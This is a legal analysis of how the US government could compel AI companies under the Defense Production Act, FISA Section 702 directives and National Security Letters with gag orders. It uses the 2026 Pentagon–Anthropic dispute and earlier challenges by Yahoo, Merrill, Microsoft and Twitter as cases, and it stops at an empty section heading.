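
Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) to supply the Korean War. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon did not carry out the threat, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026), so no court ruled on whether the DPA can override an AI company's limits on how the government uses its models.

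### How Title I works

Title I of the Act contains the powers to compel a company. An agency can put a priority rating on an order, which the supplier must then fill before its unrated orders. Suppliers cannot avoid this by refusing the order, because the president can require anyone "he finds to be capable" of performing a contract to accept it. Title I also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense.

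The Act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes the Trump administration using the Act's Title III subsidy powers for a gas pipeline to New York and power lines in Virginia. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Colin Grabow criticizes administrations of both parties for stretching the term "national defense." A president who wanted an AI model for domestic surveillance could call the work homeland security. An order under the Act could override the supplier's objection, though it would not make illegal surveillance legal.

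Commerce Department regulations generally require a company to accept a rated order that it can fill. They also bar it from charging more or imposing different terms than it would for a comparable unrated order. The company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if it does not supply the item or perform the service. But an administration can override both exceptions in a particular case through the Commerce Department, and the company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not permit the order.

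Willfully refusing a valid order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine would hardly matter to Anthropic, a $380 billion company according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), but its executives might worry about prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. A company that disobeyed the court would risk civil contempt and a daily fine, as Lavabit did.

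### Earlier uses, including on AI

Agencies routinely use priority ratings to buy defense goods, including software. During the Korean War, the government also used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, has found that presidents have barely used that power since.

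During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used the Act to prioritize vaccine contracts and direct medical supplies to domestic needs. The closest precedent for making a company produce something new is probably from March 2020, when President Trump directed the health department to require General Motors to accept contracts for ventilators. General Motors had never sold ventilators, but it was already preparing to build them with the manufacturer Ventec and did not challenge the order in court. The episode therefore does not establish that the government could have forced an unwilling company to do the same.

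President Biden applied the Act to frontier AI in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which required companies developing the largest models to report on their training, safety test results and protection of model weights. The order relied on Title VII, which lets the government collect information from industry. Republicans called this overreach, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but reporting on a model is a much smaller imposition than supplying it on the government's terms.

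### The existing model, sooner

Whether Hegseth could have compelled Anthropic to comply depends on what he would have ordered. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes a demand for priority access to a model from more ambitious demands to remove the contractual limits on its use or to retrain it.

A company would almost certainly lose if it fought an order for priority access. The government would be buying the same product as other customers and getting it first, which is how Title I is ordinarily used. The company's best objection would be that it lacked the computing capacity to serve the Pentagon without cutting off hospitals or other important customers. But Congress wrote the Act to let the president decide who gets served first, and the Act protects companies from liability to customers whose orders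 they delay in order to comply.

Priority access would not help a president get around a usage policy, because the company's limits would remain in the contract.

### The existing model without contractual limits

The Pentagon most likely wanted Claude without the contract terms that barred mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government would argue that Anthropic already sold this product, because the weights and the model's abilities would stay the same and only the terms would change. Even if the regulations let Anthropic insist on its usual terms, the Commerce Department could override them. The government could also rely on the power Congress gave the president to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

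Anthropic would reply that the limits are part of the service and that it offers Claude to no one without them. On that view, the government would be ordering something the company does not supply.

Anthropic could also point to the purpose of the two powers. The statute lets the president compel acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that Congress was deciding whom a company serves first rather than what the customer may do with the product. Allocation usually means dividing up something scarce, as the government did with copper, but giving an agency permission to use Claude for surveillance takes nothing away from other customers.

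Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, warned both sides not to expect an easy win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government. That seems right if a court considers only the Act's text, but little history supports such a broad reading.

A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that the DPA explicitly authorizes the president to direct private industry. That is a strong argument for priority access, but Congress did not clearly address whether the president can override a supplier's restrictions on use.

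Hegseth was also threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would have made his case harder to argue. A judge would want to know how the company's technology could be both too dangerous to buy and so essential that the government had to compel its sale.

The First Amendment would probably help Anthropic less here than in a dispute over retraining, because its engineers would not have to write or change anything. But without retraining, Claude could still refuse some requests that the contract allowed, so the government might not get all it wanted.

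### A newly trained model without safeguards

The government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove those trained refusals. The government's best textual argument is that the Act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency have also taken the view that the government can require companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. The order would also rest on a statute that expressly lets the president compel production, which the FBI lacked when it sought new software from Apple.

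But a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a different contract does. Baker argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. The regulations support Baker, since by default they let a company turn down an order for something it does not supply. A court would have more reason to apply the major questions doctrine to a demand for a retrained model than to a dispute over contract terms.

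Anthropic could also raise a First Amendment objection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some of the choices platforms make in selecting and arranging content with algorithms are protected expression. If decisions about training are similar, the order would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. Several justices doubted how far this principle extends, and the government would say that it was buying a military tool rather than publishing Anthropic's opinions. Even a court that found a burden on speech might uphold the order if the military's need was strong enough. Anthropic could dispute that need by pointing out that its competitors had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

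Title I also excludes "contracts of employment". The government could order a company to retrain its model, but it could not use the Act to stop the engineers from quitting.

On the law alone, a company would probably lose a dispute over priority, might lose one over contract terms, and would have a good chance of defeating an order to retrain. But the dispute might never reach a ruling. Bullock expects that a company would comply under protest, because refusing could be a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. A change to a contract would be easy to undo, but a later victory would come too late if the company had already delivered a retrained model that the government could run by itself. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth only needed to make the threat credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, not to win in court.

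### Seizing a company or its model weights

A president might decide to take over the company instead. The leading case on this is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them, 6–3. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had declined. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

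At the time, Title II of the DPA allowed the president to requisition property. Truman had not used it, and the government told the Court that the procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's history of the Act. A president who seized an AI company under the DPA today would therefore have a weaker case than Truman could have made.

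Other statutes come closer to allowing a seizure:

- **The Selective Service Act of 1948** lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses. It covers "articles or materials", so the government would have to persuade a court that a model is one. It would not cover a model for the FBI.
- **A wartime procurement law** in Title 10 of the US Code provides a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent. The president might cite the fighting in Iran, and the company could dispute whether that was enough.
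- **The Communications Act of 1934** lets the president take control of wire communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war. The government might get control of a company's network connections this way, but it is hard to see how the law would entitle it to a new model.
- **The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977** deals with foreign threats and foreign-owned property, so it is a poor fit for an American company that turns down its own government.

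Declaring a national emergency would not be enough by itself, because a declaration only activates powers that Congress has put in other laws.

The government may be able to get model weights without seizing them, by placing a rated order for a copy, since the Act's definition of "materials" includes products and related technical information. A company that runs its models only on its own servers could answer that it does not supply weights. Anthropic would find this harder to argue, because it already supplies the Pentagon and its contractors with models that run outside its control. If the government took the weights as property, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay fair compensation but would not entitle the company to refuse.

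*Youngstown* also protects model weights less well than steel mills. Truman's government held the mills for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and then gave them back. Copying weights takes far less time, and a court that ordered their return would have to trust officials to delete every copy.

### Whether the Act is still in force

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed on September 30, 2025, which suspended the legal basis for new priority ratings, according to the Haynes Boone law firm alert *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Congress revived them that November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) says that the defense bill passed in December 2025 extended them to September 30, 2026.

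A stopgap spending law kept the Act from lapsing on that date by moving the deadline to December 11, 2026, in a one-sentence amendment (Congressional Record, 2026). The law took effect on September 2, after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). In October, Trump invoked the DPA to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). The Act was still in force in early December, days before the deadline. Congress had not settled its spending bills by November 23 (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*), so another short extension was plausible. A lapse could give a company some time, but it would be unwise to plan on one, since Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times.

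A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 and narrow Title I, which the president can now use whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The bill would let him use it only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This would make a threat like Hegseth's somewhat harder to carry out, because the government would have to connect the order to a declared emergency. But the president declares national emergencies himself, so how much the bill limited him would depend on whether judges were willing to examine that connection.

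A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version. In June, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio proposed adding the bill's text to the annual defense bill (*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Davidson*, 2026). Another proposal, the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Palmer* (2026), would have extended the Act to 2031 without changing the president's powers. The House passed its defense bill in July, but the bill faced opposition from Senate Democrats protesting the Iran war (Picon, *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language*, 2026).

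The main changes in H.R. 7688 would apply to AI companies and other suppliers alike. After the dispute with Anthropic, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district is in Silicon Valley, planned a more specific amendment that would have barred federal agencies from retaliating against AI vendors. It would have protected a company from punishment for declining a contract, but a ban on retaliation alone would not settle whether the president could compel the company to accept one.

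## Secret surveillance directives under FISA

A FISA directive is a secret written order that requires a communications provider to help with surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Most of the government's power over providers comes from Section 702, which Congress added in 2008. It lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from companies in the United States without asking a judge to approve each target. According to Michigan Public (2026), agencies use Section 702 on hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it.

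Section 702 surveillance also collects messages that Americans send to foreign targets, and agencies can later search the collection for an American's name without a warrant. This is the main way a president could turn the program against people at home. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but existing directives still bind companies under the same rules, probably until March 2027.

### From certification to directive

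Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit a sworn certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works in secret. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States* requires them to attest that a significant purpose of the collection is to obtain foreign intelligence. They also promise not to intentionally target Americans, anyone known to be in the United States, or a foreigner as a way of reaching a particular person in the United States. The certification need not identify the facilities or places where the government will collect intelligence.

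The government submits the certification with its procedures for choosing targets, for limiting what agencies keep and share about Americans, and for searching the collected data. The court has 30 days to check that the paperwork is complete and that the procedures satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. It does not decide whether any particular person is a proper target. If the court finds a defect, the government must fix it within 30 days or stop collecting, but it can continue during an appeal. In an emergency, the two officials can start before the court rules if they submit the certification within seven days.

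Once the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence authorize surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, they can direct a company to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition." The company must keep the surveillance secret and disturb the target's service as little as possible. The government pays it at the prevailing rate, and nobody can sue it for complying.

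A company that objects can ask the surveillance court to modify the directive or set it aside. A judge gets the case within 24 hours and has five days to throw out a frivolous petition. Otherwise the judge has 30 days to decide whether the directive meets the statute's requirements and is lawful. If the company instead refuses to comply, the attorney general can petition for an order compelling it to, and the judge again has 30 days to decide. A company that disobeys the court's order risks contempt. Either side can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case under seal.

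Judges can extend these deadlines for good cause, but Congress wanted quick rulings. Microsoft delayed handing over its Irish emails for more than four years, while a company that refuses a directive could face a court order in about a month.

### What the company can see

A company has to know which accounts the government wants in order to comply, but the statute does not entitle it to see the certification, the procedures or the reason for choosing a target. If the company goes to court and the government asks, the judge must review the government's submissions without showing them to the company.

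A company might notice if a directive covered a US senator's account. But if the target were a journalist in London, the company couldn't tell whether the government was seeking foreign intelligence or trying to learn which American officials were talking to the press.

The company would know even less about what happened after it handed over the messages, and it could not refuse to take part in searches it never heard about. The statute requires FBI employees to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching the collection for an American, and to write down their reasons. A search for a politician or news organization generally needs the deputy director's approval, and political appointees may not take part in approving such searches. These rules would make abuse harder, but they depend on people inside the executive branch.

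### Yahoo's challenge, 2007 to 2008

Yahoo received its directives under the Protect America Act of 2007, a temporary predecessor of Section 702. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2014), Yahoo refused to comply, and on November 21, 2007, the government asked the surveillance court to compel it.

Yahoo argued mainly that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, and objected that no judge had reviewed the specific targets. The government replied that Yahoo had no right to raise its customers' constitutional claims. Had that argument succeeded, nobody could have challenged the surveillance until prosecutors used the results against a defendant, as Yahoo's lawyers explain in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014). Both courts rejected the government's argument. While Yahoo's appeal was pending, Congress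 passed Section 702, which gives providers the right to challenge directives.

On April 25, 2008, the surveillance court rejected all of Yahoo's other arguments. It held that the government did not need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence in this way, even when it targeted Americans abroad. It also found that the procedures sufficiently protected Americans whose messages the government collected incidentally.

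The lawyers couldn't read the decision until April 29, and they weren't allowed to take notes. They received a copy on May 5, and the government demanded to know that day whether Yahoo would comply. Yahoo appealed and asked the court to suspend its order. The government then asked for a contempt fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and another $420 million over the next four. Lavabit, by comparison, gave in to a fine of $5,000 a day.

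The director of national intelligence, Michael McConnell, told the court in a declaration that suspending the order "could cause great harm to the United States." Yahoo's lawyers did not have access to the declaration. On May 9 the court refused to suspend the order, and Yahoo began complying under threat of contempt, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Directives to Yahoo Pursuant to Section 105B*. Yahoo had held out for less than six months after the government went to court, and the surveillance went ahead during its appeal.

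The Court of Review ruled against Yahoo on August 22. It held that foreign intelligence was a "special need" that justified an exception to the warrant requirement, and that the government's safeguards made the surveillance reasonable. Yahoo had to argue about those safeguards without seeing much of the evidence. The government assured the court that it kept no database of information incidentally collected from Americans it had not targeted, and Yahoo could not check this. Yahoo's lawyers also did not see, until August 2014, an earlier decision in which the surveillance court had reviewed the procedures very deferentially.

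A redacted version of the appeals ruling came out in January 2009, but Yahoo's name remained secret. The government had told the lawyers to expect a 25-year wait before they could discuss the case. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Yahoo asked the court to publish the records, and the government agreed to let the company identify itself. About 1,500 pages became public in September 2014, and more followed in 2016.

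Because the case was secret, Yahoo lacked most of what had helped Microsoft. It couldn't win over foreign customers by telling them it was fighting for their privacy, or ask the public to pressure Congress. Yet The Intercept (2014), citing the Washington Post, reported that officials used the surveillance court's decision against Yahoo to press other companies to comply. Yahoo's refusal may therefore have made later refusals easier for the government to overcome.

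### Two more known challenges

At least two other companies have fought directives, and there may be more cases that remain secret. In 2014, an unnamed provider refused directives that appeared to involve an expansion of Section 702 surveillance, and the court ordered it to comply. When that ruling became public, the ACLU called it the first public evidence of a company refusing to comply with a directive under Section 702 itself.

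The third company persuaded the surveillance court in 2022 that it was not the kind of provider the statute covered, and the Court of Review agreed in 2023. The courts did not name the company, which was reportedly a data center operator. Its success, like Microsoft's, was short-lived, because Congress widened the definition of a provider when it renewed Section 702 in April 2024.

### Whether the law covers AI companies

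Section 702 already covered telephone companies, providers of electronic communication and remote computing services, and any other "communication service provider" with access to communications. According to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, the 2024 law added any other service provider with "access to equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. The new clause can cover a company that is not in the communications business and has no access to the messages themselves.

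The clause exempts businesses that serve primarily as hotels, homes, community facilities or restaurants. That Congress needed to exempt them suggests the clause is broad.

FISA probably covered companies that run chatbots even before 2024. It uses the Stored Communications Act's definition of a remote computing service, which is one that offers the public computer storage or processing, and a hosted chatbot does both. If Riana Pfefferkorn is right that prompts and replies count as electronic communications, a company's objection that a chatbot conversation involves only one person would fail. The 2024 clause would probably cover the company too, since it provides a service and has access to servers that store its users' conversations.

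The new clause fits data center operators especially well. An operator may rent out only space, power and cooling, and be unable to read what its customers store, but its staff can reach the machines. It could argue that "access" means being able to use a machine, not just walk up to it. The 2024 law weakens that argument by adding "custodian" to the people it covers, because the word suits someone who looks after equipment without using it.

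An AI company's refusal might therefore not stop the surveillance, because officials could instead issue a directive to the operator of the data center where the company rents its computers. Encryption might prevent the operator from handing over readable data, but the company's software has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it.

The definition also includes a provider's officers and employees. On its face, this lets the government address a directive to one engineer instead of the chief executive, and the duty of secrecy might discourage the engineer from telling anyone else. A court might not let the government bypass management this way, but the text protects the company less than its executives might expect.

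Section 702 poses little risk to a developer that only publishes model weights for others to run, because the developer does not hold users' conversations.

### What a directive could obtain

A directive could most easily obtain a foreign target's chatbot conversations, including any uploaded files. The government could also ask to receive new conversations as they happened. This collection might sweep in fewer Americans than email collection does, because an email account contains messages from everyone who has written to its owner, while a chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant. It could still include an American's messages if the target pasted them in, for example to ask for a summary.

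Section 702 requires providers to supply all necessary "information," which might include encryption keys. Lavabit could argue that "technical assistance" meant help attaching a device, but Section 702's wording is broader, so an AI company would have a harder time making that argument.

The statute bars the government from intentionally collecting messages that merely mention a target, so a directive could not require a company to hand over every conversation about a topic such as a protest in Washington. The company would be well placed to resist such a demand, because it would have to run the search itself and would see what the government was asking for.

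A directive probably could not require a company to retrain a model. The company's assistance must be necessary to the "acquisition" of foreign intelligence, but an agency would mostly use a retrained model to analyze messages it already had. Changing the model that a target uses, perhaps to coax out information, would also fit poorly with the requirement to minimize interference with the target's service. The government might say it needed a special model to separate the target's messages from everyone else's, but ordinary software can usually sort messages by account. For the same reasons, a directive would be a poor way to demand model weights, which are not anyone's communications.

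These conclusions rest on the statute's text because no public ruling has applied Section 702 to an AI model. If the surveillance court adopted a broader reading, the public might not find out for years.

### The lapse in 2026

Congress had set Section 702 to expire on April 20, 2026. President Trump signed a short extension on April 18, according to Kim's *Trump Signs FISA Extension Bill Into Law, White House Says* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026) reported that the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal on April 29. But the next day Congress settled for an extension to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).

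The surveillance court issued a classified opinion on the program, dated March 17. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported that the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed to press the administration to declassify the opinion before the debate on a longer renewal. The opinion was apparently still not public by June 22, ten days after Section 702 expired.

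Democratic support for another extension collapsed (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026) after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. The choice mattered because the director jointly issues the certifications and directives. On June 11 the House failed to pass a short extension before leaving for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026), and the law expired the next day.

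Companies' obligation to keep cooperating was briefly in dispute. According to Senator Mark Warner, providers told Congress in 2024 that the court's certification alone would not be enough for them because they feared losing their immunity from lawsuits (The Washington Times, 2026). Fortune (2026) wrote that continued collection would depend on how the companies responded.

The law seems clearer than those warnings suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing directives and the immunity they provide continue until the directives expire, and the surveillance court can still hear challenges, compel compliance and punish contempt. Yahoo's case is also a precedent here. The Protect America Act had expired in February 2008, before the court ruled, but the court held that it could still enforce directives issued earlier. The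 Court of Review upheld the result without addressing that point. Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) argues that Congress has since strengthened the relevant provision, and that companies that refused would risk heavy fines, even though complying would expose them to no liability.

An AI company that had not received a directive before June 12 would have a better argument, because it could say that Congress preserved existing directives but not the power to issue new ones. The government would answer that Congress also preserved the yearly authorization, which would be of limited use if officials couldn't direct new providers under it.

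By late November, Congress had not renewed the law. Senator Mike Rounds planned to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Supporters wanted to act before January, when Democrats would take control of both chambers. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who favors renewal, expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702." One pending bill would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans and would narrow the definition of a provider. The narrower definition might matter more to data center operators than to chatbot companies.

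If Congress does nothing, collection under the current authorization can continue until March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap. But after *Youngstown*, a president would struggle to compel a company to help with surveillance that Congress had allowed to lapse. The president might instead ask for voluntary help, as telephone companies provided after the September 11 attacks.

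## National Security Letters and gag orders

A National Security Letter (NSL) is a demand for customer records that the FBI issues without a judge's approval. The FBI can attach a gag order, a legal ban on telling customers or the public about the demand. Judges can also add gag orders to ordinary warrants and subpoenas. A company under a gag order can still refuse the demand, but without most of the public support that helped Microsoft and Apple.

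### What an NSL can demand

The FBI director can sign an NSL or delegate the job to a senior headquarters official or the head of a field office. The statute for communications companies, which appears in PolicyRisk's *Counterintelligence Access to Telephone Toll and Transactional Records*, requires the signer to certify that the records are relevant to an authorized investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. An investigation of an American cannot rest "solely" on activities the First Amendment protects. The word "solely" weakens the safeguard, because an official who wanted a protest organizer's records would only need another reason, such as a contact abroad.

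Each NSL must identify a particular person, organization, phone number or account, so the FBI could not use one to find everyone who had typed a certain prompt into a chatbot. It also could not get the conversations themselves, because an NSL covers records about communications rather than their contents. It could probably learn who was behind an account, which might be enough for a government trying to identify an anonymous critic.

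The statute is unclear about what else the FBI can get. One subsection requires companies to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", but the next authorizes the FBI to request only a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2008 that the shorter list was exhaustive. In June 2016, the Senate came two votes short of advancing an amendment that would have added browsing history and email metadata. An AI company therefore has a good argument for refusing to hand over anything not on the shorter list.

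Refusing an NSL is also less risky at first than refusing a court order. As the Ninth Circuit's *In re National Security Letter* (2017) explains, the FBI cannot punish a company for ignoring the letter. The FBI has to ask a court to enforce the letter, and the company risks contempt only if it disobeys the court.

The FBI issued 8,865 NSLs in 2025, down from 10,854 in 2024, according to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). One letter can contain several requests, and the 2025 letters contained 29,203. The Justice Department (2026) reported in a letter to Congress that 7,519 of these requests concerned 1,962 Americans, excluding requests for only basic subscriber details. The totals include letters to banks and credit agencies, so they do not show how many went to technology companies.

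### How the gag works and when it ends

To impose a gag, a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company can then tell only its lawyers, people whose help it needs to comply, and anyone the FBI approves, all of whom must also keep the secret. Someone who breaks the gag to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

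Since the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, a company has been able to get a judge to review a gag order just by notifying the government, which must then apply to a court within 30 days. The review statute (text on FindLaw) requires the government to give specific facts rather than a bare assurance. But the gag stays in force during the review, the judge has no deadline, and the government can show its evidence to the judge alone.

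The FBI must also review gags without a request from the company. Under its *Termination Procedures*, adopted in November 2015, a gag ends three years after the full investigation began or when the investigation closes, whichever comes first, unless the FBI decides secrecy is still necessary. If the FBI keeps the gag at the three-year mark, it must review the gag again when the investigation closes. After that, the procedures require no further review, so a gag can last indefinitely unless the company goes to court. The procedures also exclude letters from older investigations that had already closed and passed the three-year mark.

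### Nicholas Merrill's challenge, 2004 to 2015

In February 2004, an FBI agent delivered an NSL to Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small New York internet company called Calyx. "It was not stamped or signed by a court or a judge," Merrill recalled in Frontline's *Gag Order Gone, Secrets of a National Security Letter are Revealed* (2015). He refused to hand over the records it sought and sued with the ACLU's help, under the name John Doe. The FBI eventually withdrew its demand, according to The Intercept (2015), but Merrill remained under the gag order.

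The refusal had protected the customer, and Merrill avoided a fine like Lavabit's, but he took much longer to win the right to talk about it. The Southern District of New York's *Merrill v. Lynch* (2015) recounts how Judge Victor Marrero struck down the NSL statute in 2004 and Congress amended it while the government appealed. Marrero struck down the new gag rules in 2007. The following year an appeals court upheld most of them, but held that judges could not simply accept the FBI's certification and that the government had to go to court if a recipient objected. Congress wrote much of that ruling into the 2015 law.

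Marrero still upheld the gag in 2009 because the investigation was continuing. Merrill was allowed to identify himself in 2010 and to name the FBI's target in 2014, but he still could not disclose parts of an attachment listing the records the FBI had wanted.

By 2015 the government's case for secrecy had become hard to take seriously. It would let Merrill reveal that the FBI had asked for a "telephone number," but not that it had asked for "telephone numbers." It also wanted to hide a request for phone-location records, which the FBI no longer sought through NSLs, in case a future administration changed the policy. Marrero lifted the rest of the gag that August, noting that other government documents had already disclosed much of the same information. Just Security described the ruling as the first to fully invalidate an NSL gag.

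The ruling took effect on November 30, 2015. According to Jonathan Manes, who represented Merrill, Merrill could then reveal that the government believed it could use NSLs to obtain cellphone locations, online purchases and IP addresses. By then, Congress had rewritten the statute twice without hearing openly from Merrill about what the FBI had demanded.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling in 2017

Two larger companies, the phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, challenged five NSLs from 2011 to 2013. A district judge found the gag rules unconstitutional in 2013 but upheld them after Congress amended them. The Ninth Circuit also upheld the amended rules in July 2017.

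The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech, because the gag bans speech about a particular subject. The government had to show that the gag was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and nobody disputed that national security was one. The companies argued that a firm with millions of customers could disclose that it had received one letter without alerting the target, and that the law should not allow indefinite gags. Judge Sandra Ikuta answered that the FBI has to consider each recipient individually, including how many customers it has, and that a judge can order regular reviews or end the gag.

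Ikuta considered it irrelevant that some, or even most, recipients never ask for a review. That is reasonable when deciding whether the statute is constitutional on its face, but recipients' failure to ask matters a great deal for preventing abuse, because an FBI that wanted to misuse NSLs could prefer companies that rarely object. Judge Andrew Hurwitz restated the holding in 2022, in the Ninth Circuit's *Merrick Garland v. Under Seal*.

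### Gag orders from judges

When investigators get a warrant for a customer's email or chatbot conversations, the company may be the only one who would tell the customer. Section 2705(b) of Title 18 lets a judge forbid the company from doing so for as long as the judge "deems appropriate". The judge must have reason to believe that telling the customer would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously jeopardize the investigation.

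Microsoft challenged this law in April 2016. In its complaint, Microsoft reported receiving 5,624 federal demands for customer data over 18 months. Secrecy orders accompanied 2,576 of them, and 1,752 of those orders had no end date. Microsoft argued that the orders violated its right to speak and its customers' right to learn that the government had searched their files.

In February 2017, Judge James Robart let Microsoft's free-speech claim proceed but dismissed its Fourth Amendment claim because the company could not assert its customers' rights. That October, the Justice Department told prosecutors to justify each secrecy order individually and, except in unusual cases, to ask for no more than a year. Microsoft then dropped the suit. It had won an improvement for its customers, but the improvement rested on department policy, which a later administration could change without approval from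 Congress or a court.

Secrecy orders have already covered searches of politicians' records. During President Trump's first term, prosecutors investigating leaks obtained records of two members of Congress and 43 congressional staff members. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in December 2024 that the prosecutors had not told the judges who approved the secrecy orders that the records belonged to people in Congress. He found no evidence that the career prosecutors had political motives. But a judge may approve a gag order without knowing whose records it covers, and the targets could not complain because they did not know about the search.

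A company can sometimes stop such a demand without publicity. In 2023, Special Counsel Jack Smith, who was investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 election, sought phone records of Republican members of Congress. AT&T told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had questioned the legal basis for one subpoena, and that Smith's office then dropped it. AT&T could object because it knew whose records the government wanted. Verizon complied with similar subpoenas, which it said listed phone numbers without names.

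Congress responded in November 2025 with a provision in a spending law that required providers to notify Senate offices of demands for the offices' data and let senators sue for at least $500,000 per violation. The House voted 426–0 a week later to repeal it. A broader bill, the NDO Fairness Act, would have limited secrecy orders to 90 days at a time for everyone and required judges to explain them in writing. The House passed versions in 2022 and 2023, but neither became law.

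### Why companies report ranges

A company under a gag can publish the number of national security demands it receives only as a range starting at zero. Depending on how it groups the demands, it can report a range such as 0 to 99 once a year or 0 to 249 twice a year. If it reports FISA orders separately, it must also wait 540 days before counting the first order for a new product or service. The public might therefore learn nothing for a year and a half about the first directive for a new kind of AI service.

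Twitter wanted to publish exact figures for the national security requests it received in the second half of 2013. The FBI said the figures were classified, and Twitter sued in 2014. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit ruled for the government, accepting that exact numbers could help foreign adversaries work out which services were safe to use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024, ten years after the period the figures covered.

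The government's concern is plausible, especially for a small service, where disclosing a single demand might alert its target. But the ranges also hide changes that could reveal abuse. OpenAI's range of 0 to 249 could mean no demands in six months or nine a week. Google reports national security demands company-wide, so its figures do not show how many concerned its AI model, Gemini. The official national totals would show a large increase in NSLs, but the government compiles them itself and does not break them down by company.

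### What a gag takes away from a refusal

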